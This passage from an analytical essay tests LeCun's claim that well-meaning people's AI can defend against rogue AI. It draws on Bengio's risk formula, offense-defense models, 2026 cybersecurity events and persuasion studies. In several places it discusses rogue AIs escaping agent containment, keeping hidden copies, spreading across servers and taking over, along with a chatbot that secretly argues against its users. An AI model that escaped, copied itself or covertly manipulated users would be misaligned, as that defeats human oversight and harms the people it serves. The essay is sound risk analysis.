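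LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the July attack is little evidence of whether AI is inherently uncontrollable. But poor security would also weaken his premise that good actors would have the stronger AI. A lab that can't contain its own agents may also be unable to prevent the theft of a leading model's weights, which would immediately erase much of the good actors' lead.

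### Open weights

LeCun wants developers to publish their models, which would give attackers the same models as everyone else. He and Bengio argued about this on Facebook in October 2023, after LeCun urged AI scientists who trust the technology, whom he called the "silent majority", to speak up. According to VentureBeat, Bengio said that nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe, and compared publishing such systems to freely handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, saying that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, sided with Bengio. Bengio added that restricting access could reduce the harm, though it could not remove all risk.

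LeCun's reply is about what AI is for, and whoever downloads a model can ignore that. His better answer is that published models also help defenders. A formula in Bengio's FAQ makes it easier to see what is at stake:

Risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the probability that a midsize company will be able to afford a superhuman AI within ten years. If that happens, B is the probability that somebody tells such an AI to do something catastrophic, and C is the probability that somebody's instructions make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that defenses prevent a catastrophe anyway.

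Bengio says that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. For example, if each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting something catastrophic, the chance that at least one tries is about 63% with a million people and about 0.1% with a thousand.

This calculation leaves D unchanged, which LeCun would dispute. If restricting access deprived many defenders of good AI, D would fall and cancel part of the benefit. How far it would fall depends on whether defenders need their own copy of the weights. Many could pay a company to use its closed model, although they would then depend on the company's prices and permission. Attackers have more to gain from publication than defenders do, because a company can watch for misuse of a closed model and cut off the user.

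Publication is also irreversible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor a model or take it back once its weights are public. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when video of this testimony circulated in November 2026, LeCun replied on X that Amodei had always exaggerated the risks to get open models banned and keep control himself. Anthropic says it never sought a ban. Even if LeCun is right about Amodei's motives, nobody can recall a published model.

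LeCun's deeper reason for publishing is political. He expects everyone to use AI assistants for everything they do digitally, so a few companies that controlled the assistants would control what people read and hear. He told Fridman that this would endanger democracy, and compared restricting access to AI to the Ottoman Empire's long ban on printing in Arabic. He acknowledged that the printing press had led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, but thought the press was clearly worth having.

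Some people who take the dangers of AI more seriously share this concern. *All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, warns that fear of AI can lead people to think the "good guys must win" and must therefore be in charge. The essay argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI. It also points out that AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so perhaps only a few organizations will be able to afford them. Publishing weights does little to change this, because the largest models need data centers to run at scale.

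LeCun therefore has to choose how large a lead he wants the good side to have. A few companies could preserve a large lead by keeping their best models to themselves, which Mills says some people see as a solution, but LeCun considers that concentration of power the greater danger. Even secrecy might not preserve the lead for long. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, which means training cheaper models on Claude's answers and doesn't require access to its weights.

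## Whether defense can keep up with attack

Even if well-meaning people have the stronger AI and it obeys them, they may not be able to prevent a catastrophe. That depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or survive the attack. If attacking is easy enough, a much weaker side can still do terrible harm.

Bengio wrote in July 2024 that a majority of good AIs might not defeat a minority of rogue ones, because the rogue AIs could pick a form of attack that strongly favors the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon. An attacker can develop a pathogen in secret and release it without warning, and it spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. Bengio still wants people to work on countermeasures, but he doubts they can count on finding them in time.

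Being ahead on average is not enough for defenders, because attackers choose where to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that discusses LeCun's "good AI" by name, states as a theorem that if attackers can win in even one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defense fails. This is nearly true by definition, but it shows that LeCun's argument requires good AI to hold in every domain where a single defeat would be catastrophic. The post's speculative assessment is that attackers are now strongly ahead in biology and moderately ahead in hacking, while the balance in persuasion is uncertain.

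### How good a defense has to be

A defense that stops 99% of attacks still lets some through, just as a hunter that finds 99% of a rogue AI's copies leaves some running. If the defense faces 100 independent attacks, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A 99% success rate is excellent for a spam filter, but it isn't enough when each attack could kill millions of people.

Several layers of defense can stop far more attacks than one. If there are three independent layers and each stops 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, and the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds falls to about 10%. But if whatever beats one layer also beats the others, the extra layers add nothing, and at least one of the 100 attacks is almost certain to succeed. Defending AIs built on the same few models could easily share the same weaknesses.

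LeCun could reply that 100 serious attempts is far too high an estimate, because few people want a catastrophe. If there were only one attempt, a defense that stops 99% of attempts would have a 1% chance of failing. This reply is fair for human attackers, who are rare and get tired, but weaker for a rogue AI, which could run many attempts at once.

The risk in Bengio's formula depends heavily on D, the probability that defenses prevent a catastrophe. If the other three probabilities, A, B and C, are each 0.5, again only as an illustration, the risk is 0.375 × (1 − D). That is about 19% if D is 0.5, 3.75% if D is 0.9, and 0.375% if D is 0.99.

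Bengio defined D in terms of "existing defensive measures", whereas LeCun relies on defending AIs that nobody has built yet. A reader who agrees with LeCun could therefore give a low value to D as Bengio defines it and still think the real risk is small. Bengio notes that societies developed their present protections, such as those against crime, to deal with humans, and that these may not work against a stronger intelligence. He also expects safe AIs to improve the defenses, for example by detecting pathogens and tracking fraud. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, because D has to be high by the time superhuman AI becomes affordable.

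### When both sides get better tools

LeCun is confident that defenses will keep up. He told Fridman that throughout history every advance has met a countermeasure, in "a cat and mouse game". But defenders can learn from an attack only if they survive it. When LeCun compared AI to jet engines, as he often does, in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, the editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died before aviation became so safe. Aviation could survive those losses because no single crash threatened everyone.

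Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. The software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders fix what they find. The expected number of zero days is then

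min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N

The number of zero days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides work equally hard. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect nine zero days, because the two sides have mostly found different flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

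Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a long border but a large enough one can cover it all. LeCun could base a serious argument on this pattern, since powerful AI on both sides might eventually favor defense. However, the world would have to get through the most dangerous period first. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern holds for every kind of conflict, and give missile defense as a probable exception.

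The same model shows why being stronger may not be enough. If the defenders find 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds only 10, the attacker can still expect one zero day. The defenders' ninefold advantage greatly reduces the danger, but the attacker may need only one flaw.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, and it assumes that defenders make the effort to defend themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag in cybersecurity, points out that if a company invests nothing in defense, an attacker gains an advantage from even a small investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe, however, expect that automated tools may lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

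### Software flaws in 2026

Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so the company restricted it to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. Project Glasswing, as the program was called, is close to what LeCun has in mind, since well-meaning people had the better AI first. The head start was short, because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public about two months later, though with safeguards.

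Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by VulnCheck, a security firm critical of the program. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw stops being useful to an attacker as soon as a defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to write the repair, test it and get users to install it. A smarter AI can speed up writing and testing more easily than installation.

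AI has also increased the total number of known flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, so they have not managed to use most of what AI has uncovered. But that share has hardly changed, so if the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too.

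Defenders did well in October, when researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on October 21. News of the flaws had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear of attack. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. This case fits LeCun's argument well, because well-meaning people found the flaws with AI and fixed them in time, and websites can recover from being shut down for a few days.

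In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect such successes. Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them, so giving defenders powerful tools often shifts the balance in their favor. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the best place to stop misuse is usually outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link. This supports LeCun's view that people should strengthen defenses rather than restrict AI. The reasoning is strongest for software, because its makers can inspect the code, test it before release and send the same repair to millions of computers, which people can't do with the human body.

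### Screening what people see

LeCun's own evidence comes from content moderation. He told TIME that automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook had been about 25% five years earlier, and that "the proportion of hate speech taken down automatically was 95%" in the previous year. The 95% figure could mean that AI caught 95% of all hate speech, or that AI rather than users first flagged 95% of the posts Facebook removed. Under the second reading, the figure could be high even if Facebook missed most hate speech. LeCun acknowledged that the systems were far from perfect and that every prohibited post they let through was a failure.

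The personal assistants that LeCun expects to filter out manipulation like spam would have to counter AI that can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI moved people's opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

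As far as is known, the people in these conversations had no assistant screening the messages, so the results show what LeCun's assistant would have to stop, but not whether it could. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An assistant that condensed incoming messages might therefore remove much of the AI's advantage without judging whether anything was true. But the sender would still be as persuasive as a champion debater and could talk to millions of people at once.

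*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a defense. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. But later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments. This is good evidence that AI can repair some of the damage, at least when the damage is a mistaken belief, though a correction is less useful to somebody who has already sent money to a scammer.

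An assistant could also manipulate its user. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something similar on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their views moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. This is reassuring about an assistant that only slips in arguments, but LeCun's assistant would have more power because it would also decide which messages its user saw.

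AI persuasion may also be less dangerous than the laboratory results suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no real-world evidence of it working on that scale, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. If it has had little effect because people can simply stop reading, LeCun is right to be calm about propaganda, but defending AIs are not the main reason.

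### Why biology is harder

LeCun and Bengio agree that countries rarely use biological weapons because the attacker can't be sure of staying safe from the disease. LeCun wrongly told Fridman that nobody had ever used them; Japan did so in China during the Second World War. But he is right that the danger to one's own side is a strong deterrent. Bengio adds that even an attacker with a cure could not rely on it, because the pathogen would mutate. The deterrent LeCun relies on would not apply to a rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, which is the case Bengio fears most.

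LeCun's other reason for calm is that the laboratory work is difficult. He compared it to building a rocket engine, where even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions would blow up a dozen engines before one worked. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, which gives LeCun some support. But those models are well over a year old, and trained biologists might get more out of AI than novices do. The result also concerns how hard it is to attack, so it would be just as reassuring if there were no defending AIs.

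If an attacker released a dangerous pathogen, the defenders would start late. They would have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, and design, test, manufacture and deliver a treatment or vaccine. AI can help most with the design, which may not be the slowest step. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorize it until December, so an AI that designed it in a minute would have saved only a few days.

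A stronger AI might fail even to design a defense. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable system for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. There may be no good cure to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may tilt the balance further in their favor.

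Defending AIs would be more useful before a biological weapon is released than after. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to screen genetic sequences for dangerous ones, which could stop a weapon while the attacker still needs a supplier. LeCun's argument depends on this kind of defense in biology, but screening works only if suppliers everywhere adopt it, because an attacker needs to find just one that hasn't.

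### What kind of police

Human police mostly respond to crimes that have already happened, and they prevent others largely through the threat of prison. A rogue AI might also be deterred from a fight it expected to lose, since it can't achieve its goals if people delete it. But it would have less to fear if it had hidden copies of itself, and the police couldn't punish it if its attack had wiped them out.

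Like the police, LeCun's good AI would have to obey the law, and according to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, this could prevent it from stopping the bad one. If the owner of a suspicious AI refused to cooperate, perhaps only an official police AI could intervene, and only if the suspect was breaking the law in that jurisdiction. Meanwhile, a rogue AI could break into servers in any country and hire people with stolen money. The defenders would also have advantages, such as legal funding, public trust and help from the authorities. Governments could give defending AIs wider powers, but then one that went wrong would be more dangerous.

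In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, and people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. He thinks ordinary measures such as better cybersecurity are unlikely to solve this. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct. Neither is acceptable to LeCun, who wants AI to be widely available and submissive to humans.

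In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes also fears that researchers following LeCun's design could learn to build powerful AIs that care nothing for people, and perhaps publish the method, before anyone knows how to build friendly ones. Dangerous AIs would then exist before the good AIs that LeCun expects to stop them.

LeCun's different versions of the argument also need different balances between attack and defense. His hunter needs attack to be easy, because it has to break into the rogue AI's computers and destroy it, while his screening assistant needs defense to be easy, because it has to keep hostile messages out. Both could be true, since Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that the balance depends on the goal, the kind of conflict and who is fighting. In computer security, though, the two needs conflict. If computers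 are easy to break into, the hunter can reach the rogue AI, but the rogue AI can also spread. If good AI makes computers almost impossible to break into, a rogue AI will struggle to spread, but the hunter will struggle to remove one that already controls a well-defended data center, and somebody would have to go there and cut the power.
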